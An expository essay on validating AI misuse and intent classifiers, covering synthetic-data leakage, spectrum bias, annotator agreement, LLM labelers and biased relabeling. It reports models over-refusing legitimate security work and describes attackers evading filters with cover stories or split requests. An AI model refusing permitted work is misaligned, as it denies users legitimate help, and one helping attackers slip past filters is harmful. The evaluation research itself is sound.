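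The style of synthetic text can also reveal its label. *Fence* (2026), a paper on small guardrail models, includes a prompt that asks a language model to pick the synthetic sample from a pair. The prompt lists signs such as vague or overly generic wording, unnatural coherence, and technical terms used without real understanding. In every pair, the safe sample is real and the harmful one is synthetic, so a classifier tested on such a mix could get a perfect score just by detecting machine-written text. To guard against this, a designer can have the same model write both the benign and the malicious cases, then add real benign requests and see whether the classifier treats them differently from the synthetic benign ones.

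A classifier can also score misleadingly well on prompts it saw in training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one guard model's accuracy was 91.0% on published prompts and 33.8% on newly written ones, perhaps partly for this reason.

### Assigning people a purpose

Lie-detection researchers have a similar problem, because they often can't establish who is lying in a real police interview. Many of them therefore tell participants what to intend. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019) recruited 80 students. Half had to plan to install a virus on a university computer and prepare a cover story, and the others planned to install a harmless presentation program. A research assistant posing as a help-desk employee stopped each student before they plugged in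 their USB stick, then asked what they had been about to do and how they had planned it.

Neither human raters nor software found that the liars' answers were less detailed or less plausible overall. This could mean that false intentions leave few traces in language, and earlier experiments had also given mixed results. Or the staging may have been too weak. Some students in the truthful group told lies, and some in the lying group told truths. Both groups also averaged below 3 on a seven-point scale of how much they believed they would be liable for damage from a virus.

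More important for intent classifiers, the students with the virus weren't malicious. They wanted to complete a study and get their participation credits, and they were doing what the experimenters had asked. Their role gave them something to hide but no bad purpose, so a result from such a study may carry over better to detecting lies than to detecting bad purposes. Anthropic's red-teamers were in much the same position.

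The US Department of Homeland Security assigned roles to volunteers to test Future Attribute Screening Technology, a program meant to detect hostile intent from signs such as heart rate and skin temperature. The In These Times article *Uncle Sam's 'Mal-intent'* describes a 2008 test with three roles: no "mal-intent", mal-intent without a device, and mal-intent with smuggling. Scientific American reported that the department claimed accuracy of around 70% in laboratory tests. The psychologist Tom Ormerod doubted that people told to carry out a "disruptive act" resemble real terrorists. He also worried that passengers and screeners would behave differently if they knew about the test.

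*Detecting Lies via a Theme-Selection Strategy*, however, cites a meta-analysis which concluded that findings about deception aren't laboratory artifacts, because lies are about equally detectable in a variety of situations. But the paper acknowledges difficulties in generalizing when the stakes matter. The meta-analysis is also of limited help for misuse filters, since many requests, such as a question about how a piece of malware survives a restart, contain no claim that could be a lie.

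### Requests from a setting that settles the purpose

The student defense competition studied by Campbell and colleagues avoids most of this staging. The students faced professional attackers and wrote their prompts because they needed answers. The setting makes it very likely that none of them planned a crime, but it is less certain that every prompt was defensive. One student asked for an attack tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, for the legitimate purpose of training competitors for a try-out.

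Besides the higher refusal rate for prompts with a claim of authorization, described earlier, Campbell and colleagues report large differences by wording and task:

| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| With an offensive term such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without one | 11.2% |
| About making systems more secure | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

Prompts with offensive terms were refused much more often than those without, but they account for few of the refusals. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of the prompts contained such a term, so roughly 250 of the 291 refusals came from prompts without one. Prompts with both an offensive term and a claim of authorization had the highest refusal rate in the terminology and authorization comparisons, 50.0%, but by the same arithmetic there were only about ten of them. Prompts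 with and without the terms may also have asked for different things, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the words.

Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and "potentially harmful", so a full answer that ended with a warning could count as a refusal. When three of them read 200 replies, they judged 35% to be refusals, compared with 50% by the phrase search. They conclude that the published rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't quite follow. The two methods agreed on 80% of the replies, which means that the readers rejected 35 of the 100 coded refusals and found 5 refusals among the other 100 replies. The sample probably contained extra coded refusals on purpose, since only 12.2% of all replies were coded that way. If the same error rates hold for the whole dataset, the corrected refusal rate is

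0.65 × 12.2% + 0.05 × 87.8% ≈ 12.3%

So the overall rate may be about right, but it could also be several points off in either direction, because the estimate of missed refusals is based on five replies.

The biggest limitation is that the dataset contains no attackers. It can be used to estimate false positive rates but not sensitivity or precision, and a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score. The three models refused 19.5%, 10.2% and 6.6% of the prompts, but we can't tell from these numbers alone whether the third model was better at recognizing defenders or just more willing to help anyone.

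The models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, are also old. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten much newer models on 430 software vulnerabilities. Each model had to explain the flaw, then demonstrate it, and finally write a working exploit. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. Refusing legitimate-looking work is clearly still a problem among newer models.

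However, these percentages aren't comparable with the competition's 12.2%, because "safe" means something different. Saebo and colleagues count every request for an explanation as safe and every request for an exploit as risky. For requests for demonstrations, security experts rated how far a correct answer would take someone toward a usable attack. To check these ratings, Saebo and colleagues gave two models finished demonstrations and asked for exploits. With demonstrations from the most dangerous level, each model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 and 21 without them. This is good evidence that the ratings track danger, but the labels still depend on what is requested, so refusing a hired tester who needs an exploit counts as correct.

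### Spectrum bias

Test cases with known intent tend to be clearer than the cases a classifier handles in use, so results on them can be too favorable. Medical researchers call this error spectrum bias. A new diagnostic test can look excellent when its developers try it on very sick patients and healthy volunteers, then do worse on ordinary patients with mild or confusing symptoms.

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, credit Ransohoff and Feinstein with describing the problem in 1978 and measured it directly. Using blood samples from 856 residents of a German county, they compared several antibody tests with a laboratory measure of how well the blood neutralized the virus. They then removed the 241 samples with borderline values and recalculated the results. With the same test and cutoff, one test's sensitivity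 rose from 85.3% to 95.9%, close to the manufacturer's figure of 97.3%, while its specificity hardly changed.

*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* discusses a laboratory study in which police officers judged whether people were on drugs. The experimenters controlled how clear the cases were by setting the dose. Officers were less accurate at the lower dose for every drug tested at two doses, and the highlighted results came from three and six times the usual prescription. A synthetic prompt that openly asks for help with a nuclear weapon is a bit like the sixfold dose, because the intent is unusually easy to detect.

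The size of the bias varies. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies in which designs that recruited patients and healthy people separately overestimated diagnostic performance about threefold, measured as an odds ratio rather than as sensitivity. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found little change after dropping the four studies with such designs. However, only five studies remained, and the 95% interval for their pooled sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so a fairly large bias could have gone unnoticed.

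For an intent classifier, the bias comes largely from the mix of cases. Here is an invented filter that does equally well on each kind of request in testing and in use:

| Kind of malicious request | Share the filter flags | Share of test cases | Share of real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a harmful aim | 98% | 80% | 10% |
| Hides the aim behind a cover story | 60% | 15% | 40% |
| Splits the attack into harmless-looking pieces | 10% | 5% | 50% |

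Weighting the flag rates by the test mix gives a sensitivity of 88%, but weighting them by the real mix gives 39%. A developer knows the test mix but not the real one, which attackers can change once they learn what the filter catches. Reporting sensitivity separately for each kind of request is therefore more useful than reporting a single number, because readers can apply their own estimate of the mix. If staged cover stories are easier to detect than real ones, the 60% flag rate is also too high.

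The false positive rate also depends on the mix of benign cases. Yang and colleagues, who studied how conversation history changes answers, took their 150 questions from more than 66,000 crawled records. Three experts reviewed 300 candidates and kept only the questions all three accepted. Asked directly, eight models fully answered 199 of 200 clearly benign requests (25 questions per model), compared with 75.3% of the ambiguous ones. If everyone who asked was legitimate and anything short of a full answer is an error, the false positive rate is 0.5% on the clear questions, 24.7% on the ambiguous ones, and 12.6% on an even mix. A developer could get almost any figure in this range by choosing the questions.

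The bias can also make a filter look worse than it is. A benign test set of only hard cases overstates how often ordinary users get blocked, and red-teamers may be more skilled than most people who try to misuse a model.

When a condition is rare, designers often have to collect the two groups separately. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, did so for hearing tests at school entry because few children had a hearing impairment. They note that this design gives estimates of sensitivity and specificity but can't directly give predictive values, which include precision. The same holds for the nuclear test set. All of the flags on it were correct, but 73% of its prompts were concerning only because its writers chose that proportion.

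## Asking people or models to label intent, and reading their disagreement

Because test designers choose the mix of staged cases, validators also want labels for requests they didn't write. They usually get these labels by having people or language models read the requests and judge what the senders wanted.

### How the labeling works

The validator has to write guidelines, decide what annotators will see, assign annotators to each case and choose a rule for combining their answers. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues did this in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) to build AIMS, a dataset that pairs each prompt with a written statement of the user's intent and a harm label. They took prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing labeled collection, and kept those that were hard to classify, with a trial classifier estimating the chance of harm at between 35% and 65%.

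Six university students did the labeling. They all labeled the same 30 prompts as a pilot, and the researchers then finalized the guidelines. The students saw only the prompt, without its original label or one another's answers. They wrote one sentence on what the user was trying to get, then rated harm on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". Half of the annotations took less than a minute each. Only 225 of the 1,275 prompts in the final dataset had more than one annotator, so most prompts had no votes to combine.

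The guidelines told the students not to assume motives that the text didn't support. One prompt asks for an insult aimed at someone with a hairy back. Its intent statement is "Get ways to insult someone", and its label is "completely harmful", though the sender could have been writing a comedy sketch. AIMS intents therefore describe a request's content more than its sender's purpose. The rule probably makes the labels more repeatable, but it also means AIMS can't show whether a classifier recognizes malicious people.

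The students' safe-or-harmful labels differed from the original ones for 27.5% of prompts. Of all prompts, 15.2% were originally labeled safe but labeled harmful by the students, and 12.3% were the reverse. To find out which labels were more useful, Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on each set. Its average F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students' labels. Adding the intent statements raised it to 0.822.

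The paper's best classifier was rewarded during training for stating the same intent as the human annotator. It averaged 0.836 on five outside benchmarks, compared with 0.818 for a version rewarded only for the right label and format. The gain seems real, since each score lies outside the other's 95% interval. But the labels in such benchmarks come largely from other people reading prompts. The result is therefore good evidence that writing down an intent helps a classifier label prompts as human readers do, and weaker evidence that it helps identify what senders want.

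### Agreement when misuse is rare

Validators usually check labels by measuring how often annotators agree. Suppose two annotators each read the same 1,000 requests:

| | Second annotator flags | Second annotator doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| First annotator doesn't flag | 10 | 975 | 985 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 requests, so their raw agreement is 98%. Most of that comes from the requests neither of them flagged. Two people who each flagged 15 requests at random would also agree almost all the time:

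chance agreement = 0.015² + 0.985² ≈ 0.970

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.980 − 0.970) / (1 − 0.970) ≈ 0.32

Kappa is 0.32, although the rounded figures here give 0.33. It has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The annotators did much better than guessing, since they shared five flags and random flagging would have given them less than one on average. But when one of them flagged a request, the other agreed only a third of the time. That agreement rate matters most to a developer who plans to use the flags as a reference standard.

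Kappa also depends on how common misuse is. Two annotators who each misread 10% of cases, independently, agree on 82% of cases however many are malicious, because they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Their kappa is 0.64 if half of the cases are malicious, but 0.07 if only 1% are. A developer who measures kappa on a balanced test set can't expect the same value on live traffic, and should publish the counts for all four combinations of the two annotators' labels so that readers can do their own calculations.

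For AIMS, kappa was 0.55 on the safe-or-harmful label. Ferrao and colleagues say that disagreements mostly fell between neighboring points on the four-point scale rather than across the line between safe and harmful. But the two middle points, "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful", are also neighbors, and a disagreement between them crosses that line. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means one label was safe and the other harmful in more than a fifth of comparisons. That level of agreement isn't bad for prompts chosen because they were hard.

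### Why perfect agreement isn't enough

If each request has one true intent, the number of requests on which two annotators disagree is a lower limit on their mistakes. In the table above, the annotators gave different answers on 20 requests, so at least 20 of their answers were wrong. There could be many more mistakes, because both annotators could have given the same wrong answer on any of the 980 requests where they agreed.

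Careful annotators would probably agree that all 1,000 identical messages in the earlier example were benign, and they would be wrong about the 10 from malicious senders. Their agreement shows only that they interpret the text the same way.

Annotators can also agree and be wrong. If the guidelines list claims of authorization as a warning sign, annotators who follow them will all label a legitimate penetration tester as malicious. A reviewer assigned to argue against the label may catch some of these errors.

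### Three causes of disagreement

Annotators can disagree because one of them was careless, because the text leaves out something they needed, or because the case really does allow two readings. A validator can try three checks on the disputed cases:

| Cause | Same annotator labels the case again later | Annotators get more context | Annotators may answer "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The slip usually disappears | Little change beyond the effect of a second look | Little use of the option |
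| Missing context | The same guess, or a new one | Answers move together | Frequent use, until the context arrives |
| Two defensible readings | People tend to keep their own reading | The split remains | Frequent use, even with full context |

Having annotators label the same cases twice gives a rough estimate of their carelessness. Someone who slips at random on 5% of cases will contradict their earlier answer when exactly one of the two answers is a slip, which happens 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. Two people who read every case the same way and slip at this rate will also disagree on 9.5% of cases. If they actually disagree on 25%, carelessness can't explain all of it. The estimate of carelessness is too low if annotators remember their first answers, and too high if some were torn between two readings and changed their minds.

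It is best to give annotators context in stages. They first label the message alone, then label it again after seeing the rest of the conversation, and a third time after seeing any account records. The validator keeps all three labels. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages. If most labels change after annotators see the rest of the conversation, a filter that scores single messages probably lacks information it needs. Annotators should never see the filter's verdict, because they may defer to it.

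Some disagreements between annotators come from the definition of a label rather than the case. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where there is too little context to infer what a speaker intends, from vagueness, where the concept itself is poorly defined. Annotators who disagree about whether a reckless sender counts as malicious need a clearer definition of "malicious", not more context.

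The "cannot tell" option works best when it means only one thing. In AIMS, annotators used a single removal mark for nonsense, repeated prompts, prompts too ambiguous to label and anything they preferred not to label. The researchers removed 222 of 1,946 annotations (11.4%), mostly because of this mark. Some of the removed cases may have been those with the least clear intent, which would make a classifier tested on the rest look better than it is. A validator should keep these cases, count them and report how many the filter flagged.

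### When more than one label is reasonable

Annotators who see two reasonable answers usually have to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this distorts their votes. It compares forced choice, where an annotator picks one answer, with a response set, where the annotator marks every answer that seems reasonable.

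Suppose 10% of annotators think only "malicious" is a reasonable label for a request, 50% think only "benign" is, and 40% would accept either. If everyone must choose one label and the last group chooses "malicious" three times out of four, 40% of all answers will be "malicious". If that group chooses it one time in four, 20% will be. Their opinion of the request is the same in both cases, and only the way they break ties differs. A cautious security team and a team worried about blocking customers could easily break ties in opposite directions.

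Guerdan and colleagues write the general relation as

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of raters who would endorse each response set if they worked carefully, E describes their slips, F describes how they reduce each set to one forced answer, and O is the observed votes. A validator can't recover θ from O without knowing E and F, but can estimate F by asking some annotators for both a forced answer and a response set. The model assumes that slips and tie-breaking don't vary between raters on the same item. This simplifies the mathematics but is doubtful for a mixed group of specialists and students.

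### Who disagrees

Most labeling projects have too few annotators per case to tell whether disagreement follows a pattern. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety dataset from Google and two universities in which 123 people in the US each rated the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and people hired to provoke it. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 answered a list of questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" to any kind of harm made the overall rating unsafe. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

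A trust and safety expert also labeled every conversation, and a pool of five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of the conversations: in 30% the expert chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, and in 4% the reverse. A classifier that reproduced the crowd's majority perfectly would therefore be wrong about a third of the time when scored against the expert labels, mostly because it would miss replies the expert labeled unsafe.

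*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) combined these ratings with those for another 990 conversations, from 252 raters in total. Its statistical models accounted for each rater judging many conversations and each conversation having many raters. Race and gender had joint effects that neither explained alone, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Ratings also depended on how harmful the conversation was, more strongly for some groups than others.

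In one conversation, the human proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. The groups are small and the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so the exact gap means little. But a small panel's verdict could easily change with its members. If a validator drew three of these raters at random, a majority would call the reply unsafe about 63% of the time. Aroyo and colleagues say most projects use three to five raters.

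Screening raters also requires care, because frequent disagreement can reflect a sincere minority view. Homan and colleagues looked for raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, rushed, or repeated one answer, and they inspected the response patterns before removing anyone. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from error.

DICES raters judged a chatbot's reply, not a user's intent, so the sizes of these differences may not carry over. I still expect some patterns in intent labels, because a penetration tester and a fraud investigator have seen very different people send the same request.

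Professional training doesn't remove disagreement either. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 model responses in conversations about suicide, psychosis and other serious problems. Pairs of experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, but they weren't judging whether the user was suicidal. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, but it doesn't report how often clinicians agree on those signs.

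OpenAI calls the experts' reliability "fair". How reliable they were depends on how often they called a response undesirable. Their 71% to 77% agreement gives a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if they did so half the time, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they did so for one response in five.

### Turning votes into a score

Once the votes are in, a validator can take the majority answer, keep the split as a soft label, or score the classifier separately against each group of annotators. A soft label is the share of annotators who chose an answer, so four "malicious" votes out of ten give 0.4. The choice can change which filter looks better. Here is an invented panel of four security specialists and six generalists who label 1,000 requests:

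- For 900 requests, everyone says benign.
- For 60, the specialists all say malicious and the generalists all say benign.
- For 40, everyone says malicious except one generalist.

Filter A flags only the last 40 requests. Filter B flags those and the 60 disputed ones.

| Reference standard | A's sensitivity | A's false positives | B's sensitivity | B's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all ten | 100% | 0 | 100% | 60 |
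| Soft labels | 60% | 4 | 100% | 40 |
| Specialists | 40% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Majority of generalists | 100% | 0 | 100% | 60 |

With soft labels, the disputed requests count as 0.4 × 60 = 24 malicious cases and the last 40 count as 0.9 × 40 = 36. Filter A catches 36 of these 60 cases, so its sensitivity is 60%. Its total error is 24 misses plus 4 false positives, or 28. No yes-or-no filter can do better on these soft labels, because any answer to a split request contradicts at least one labeler.

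Majority vote makes A look perfect only because generalists outnumber specialists, and it hides the 60 disputed requests. Soft labels keep the dispute visible but don't show who is on each side. Scoring by group does show that, but it needs enough annotators in each group, and the validator still has to decide whose reading fits the target. For a label about technical content, I'd trust the specialists. Statistical models can instead weight annotators by their estimated error rates rather than counting every vote equally.

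A soft label is the share of annotators who call a message malicious. It is easy to mistake for p, the share of the message's senders who are malicious, but the two can differ. For example, nobody on the panel might flag the question about how malware survives a restart, which would give it a soft label of 0 even if 1% of its senders are attackers.

### Language models as annotators

Language models can label far more requests than people can, but they can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times. If a developer trains a filter on one model's labels and tests it on more labels from that model, the test won't reveal mistakes the filter learned from the model. Developers usually guard against this by comparing a sample of the model's labels with human labels.

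Ferrao and colleagues tested a model that judged whether a generated intent statement differed enough from the human one to be rejected. On 100 comparisons, the model agreed with a domain expert 74% of the time (kappa 0.48), while the expert and a second person agreed 80% of the time (kappa 0.60). With three grades of match instead of two, the model agreed with the expert 64% of the time and with the second person 51% of the time. The model's apparent accuracy therefore depends a lot on which person the researchers use as the reference.

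Forced choice can distort such comparisons further. If people who see two reasonable answers tend to choose "malicious" and the model tends to choose "benign", they will seem to disagree even if both would accept either answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the work by Guerdan and colleagues, tested this with nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. The model that looked best under standard validation performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets, which record every answer a rater finds reasonable. That figure is the worst case, but collecting response sets from a sample of annotators is a simple precaution.

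Some researchers try to do without human labels. Chen, Yin and Tsang (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback*, compared each language model's labels with those of a much smaller model, which assigned each text to the most similar group of examples. Across ten datasets, the ratio of agreements to disagreements correlated with accuracy, with coefficients between 0.72 and 0.93 for the four language models tested. The small model still needed labeled examples, equal in number to 5% of the unlabeled texts.

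Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to try to choose the best of the four models. This led them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for all ten datasets, and it was the best model on six, so picking Gemini every time without the ratio would have worked equally well. On one of the other four datasets, Gemini was almost 8 percentage points less accurate than the best model. The datasets covered things like the topic of a text or what a bank customer wants, where senders rarely have a reason to hide their intent.

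Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a different test for cases with no trustworthy human benchmark. The idea is that a good label should help a model write something like the original text:

1. A model labels a passage, for example as negative in tone.
2. A model writes many new passages from that label, with a short description of the original's topic, style and length.
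3. A program measures how similar the new passages are to the original and averages the results.
4. The program repeats the comparison with generated passages in place of the original, to see what scores a correct label would produce. If the original's score falls in the lowest 5% of these, the label fails.

The method also has two preliminary tests, and the main result doesn't count if either one fails. When the model labels a passage it generated, it should give it the label it was generated from. Passages generated from different labels should also be clearly different.

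Hansen tried the method on sentences from financial news that people had labeled as positive, neutral or negative. Where the human annotators had all agreed, the method accepted 82% of the model's labels, and the model matched the human labels 92% of the time. Where they had agreed less, the figures were 68% and 65%. The method also accepted about half of the model's positive labels on sentences that people had labeled neutral. Hansen argues that the model was often right in these cases, since the news could well have moved a share price.

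A more basic problem for malicious intent is that the method checks whether a label fits the text, not why someone sent it. A request to explain how malware survives a restart resembles other requests that a model would write from the label "benign", so that label could easily pass, whoever sent the request. The method might therefore help check labels of content, but not labels of purpose.

A model's biased labels could also pass these tests. Suppose a model wrongly associates claims of authorization with attackers. It labels a tester's request malicious, then writes malicious examples full of similar claims. All three tests could pass, because the malicious examples resemble the original request, the benign ones look different without the claims, and the model can recover its own labels. Hansen considers such matching errors in labeling and writing highly unlikely, but also points out that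 a language model uses the same network for both tasks, which makes these errors easier to imagine. A model may also recognize harmful text but refuse to write it, and then nobody can run the tests on the labels that matter most to a misuse filter.

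## Relabeling cases when someone gains from a wrong label

Careless annotators and vague definitions produce wrong labels by accident. Other labels are wrong because someone profits from the mistake. A filter scores better if its false alarms turn out to be attacks, and an attacker keeps an account if a reviewer mistakes the traffic for research. "Adversarial relabeling" can mean three things:

- Reviewers argue against a label on purpose, to find out whether it holds up.
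- Senders shape their requests or account records so that anyone who labels them will choose "benign".
- People tamper with the feedback that developers turn into labels, such as appeals, user reports and training data.

Only the reviewers' arguments are a tool for the validator. The disguises and the tampering are threats to the labels.

### How to challenge a label

Reviewers who can see the existing label may confirm it because they saw it. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that annotators who saw a proposed label leaned toward it in some image datasets but hardly at all in others. Similarly, medical trials probably overstate a treatment's benefit when the people judging the outcomes know who received it, according to the systematic review *The impact of blinding on trial results*. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*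 cites earlier reviews that put the exaggeration at 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

A validator can guard against this with a procedure like the following:

1. Draw cases from all four combinations of label and verdict, including those where the label and the filter agree. Record what share of each group you drew.
2. Have a new reviewer label each case from the definition, the request and its context. Hide the original label, the filter's verdict and the group the case came from.
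3. Where the new label differs from the old one, assign one person to argue for "malicious" and another to argue for "benign". Do the same for a random share of the cases where the two labels match. Each argument must point to something in the record.
4. Let someone who wrote neither argument decide, under a rule fixed before the review began. For example, a label changes only if the record contains a fact that the original annotator missed or misread. The rule has to be equally strict in both directions, and "unknown" is an allowed answer.
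5. Keep the original labels, and publish the filter's scores under both sets along with the number of changes in each direction.

The rule has to come first because someone who sets the standard of proof after seeing the scores can push them either way.

Some evidence suggests that arguing about labels makes them more accurate. In *Cicero* (2018), paid online workers who argued over several turns about what a text said improved their accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for workers who saw a single round of argument. *TRAE* (2026) had language models debate uncertain labels for company sustainability information, with another model as judge. The resulting labels matched expert labels more often than a majority vote did.

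*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports less encouraging results. When simulated debaters started from the labels that two experts had originally chosen, their debates recovered only about half of the answers the experts later agreed on. In another test, GPT-4o played both experts from the start, and the two versions disagreed on 110 of 825 utterances. Debate brought the two versions to agreement on 100 of those, but only 21.8% of the 110 ended up with the experts' answer.

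A good argument can expose an overlooked line or a weak inference, but it adds nothing to the record that the annotators already had.

### Rechecking only the filter's apparent mistakes

It is tempting to skip the cases where the filter and the label agree, since rechecking them takes the most work. Here is what that does to an invented test with 100 malicious and 1,000 benign cases:

| | Malicious cases (flagged) | Benign cases (flagged) | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
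|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 100 (90) | 1,000 (50) | 90% | 5.0% |
| After rechecking the 50 apparent false alarms | 120 (110) | 980 (30) | 92% | 3.1% |
| After also rechecking the 950 unflagged "benign" cases | 139 (110) | 961 (30) | 79% | 3.1% |

The developer first rechecks the 50 apparent false alarms and relabels 20 of them as malicious. All 20 changes may be correct, but this recheck could only improve the scores, because each disputed case either stays a mistake or becomes a success for the filter. Reviewers then find 19 malicious cases among the 950 that the filter did not flag. These are only 2% of that group, but counting them lowers sensitivity to 79%. Three would have been enough to bring it below the original 90%.

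Reviewing a random sample of the 950 takes less work. If reviewers checked 190 of them and found 4 malicious ones, they would estimate 20 in the whole group and a sensitivity of 79%. The 95% interval for sensitivity would be wide, roughly 65% to 88%. Reviewers should also sample the 90 flagged cases labeled malicious, because any benign ones among them are hidden false positives.

Medical testers call the one-sided version discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration warns against it in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) and points out that even deciding the disputed cases by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. With the numbers above, flipping a coin for each of the 60 disputed cases would on average raise sensitivity from 90% to 96% and lower the false positive rate from 5% to 2.6%.

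In the guidance's example of 220 patients, a new test has a true sensitivity of 86.3%, but the revised table would give 97.8%. Nobody retests the 211 patients on whom the new and old tests agree, although both tests are wrong about seven of them. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements. For an unbiased estimate, testers have to apply a true reference standard to at least some of the cases where the two tests agree.

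Published studies have still used this practice. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*, a test for one kind of bacterium disagreed with the comparison method on three of 58 specimens. Retesting the disputed specimens raised the test's reported sensitivity from 91% to 100% and its specificity from 96% to 100%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* took a better approach. Its researchers investigated the disagreements and reported the findings, but didn't recalculate the scores.

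Makers of misuse filters have also relabeled cases this way. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the company Astroware reviewed 1,420 of its filter's failures on public benchmarks against its own written policy and blamed 51.5% of them on wrong benchmark labels. Relabeling lowered the reported miss rate of the smaller of its two models from 9.5% to 3.1% and the false positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%. Some of the corrections are easy to accept, such as changing the "harmful" label that one benchmark gave to "Tell me a joke about men." Astroware also counted 97% of the reviewed false positives as real errors by the filter, which a company interested only in a better score might not have done.

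Astroware calls the revised figures conservative because it still counted unreviewed and ambiguous failures as failures. But it didn't review the filter's apparent successes. If the benchmarks often label harmless prompts as harmful, as Astroware argues, the filter probably flagged some of those prompts too, and each one is a false positive that counts as a success. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts under each label and the filter makes errors at the originally reported rates. Relabeling 77% of the misses, the share Astroware found to be harmless, gives a false positive rate of about 4.0%. If 5% of the "harmful" prompts that the filter flagged were also harmless, the rate would be 7.9%.

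*GLiGuard* (2026) draws a similar conclusion after inspecting some of its classifier's errors. It found debatable labels and inferred that the true false positive rate was lower than the rate measured on the benchmarks.

Blind review doesn't remove the bias that comes from choosing which cases to recheck. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers rechecked all 84 cases in which an automated judge and a human labeler disagreed about whether an attack on a model had worked. They saw only the request and the response. They changed the human label in 16 of the judge's 74 apparent misses and 2 of its 10 apparent false alarms. Blinding makes those 18 changes more believable, but they could only help the judge, because the reviewers saw no cases where it had agreed with the labeler.

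A control sample of undisputed cases fixes this. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* cites a 2020 project that included such a sample when it used disagreement between models to pick difficult examples for trained annotators. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used one model's disagreements to choose cases for relabeling, so it hid the model's answers from the annotators, tested several other models, and warned readers about that model's scores.

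In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), annotators read 1,000 randomly chosen posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 27 unsafe. Bluesky's moderation service had labeled only six of those 27, a sensitivity of 22%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 41%. Rechecking only the posts that the service had labeled would have missed the other 21.

### Signals that lose their value once they are rewarded

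Even a careful review can fail if senders know what reviewers look for. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books could help an admissions office choose students. But if parents learn that the number counts, they can fill their homes with books nobody reads.

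Their model is a game with two players. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". Contestant starts with a record x and may change it to y at a cost c(x, y), for a payoff of

f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to Contestant, so Contestant changes a rejected record whenever a version that Jury would accept costs less than 2. Jury's score is the probability that its verdict matches the true class of the original record x, so Jury needs a rule that stays accurate after Contestant responds to it.

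Suppose each added book costs 0.02 and the school wants families that really own more than 50. A family will buy up to 99 books to get in, so the school should require 150. A family with 50 books would then have to buy 100, which costs exactly 2 and isn't worth it. This rule accepts the right families, but a family that really owns 60 books has to buy 90 useless ones. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) studies this side effect, in which guarding against gaming makes it harder for honest people to qualify.

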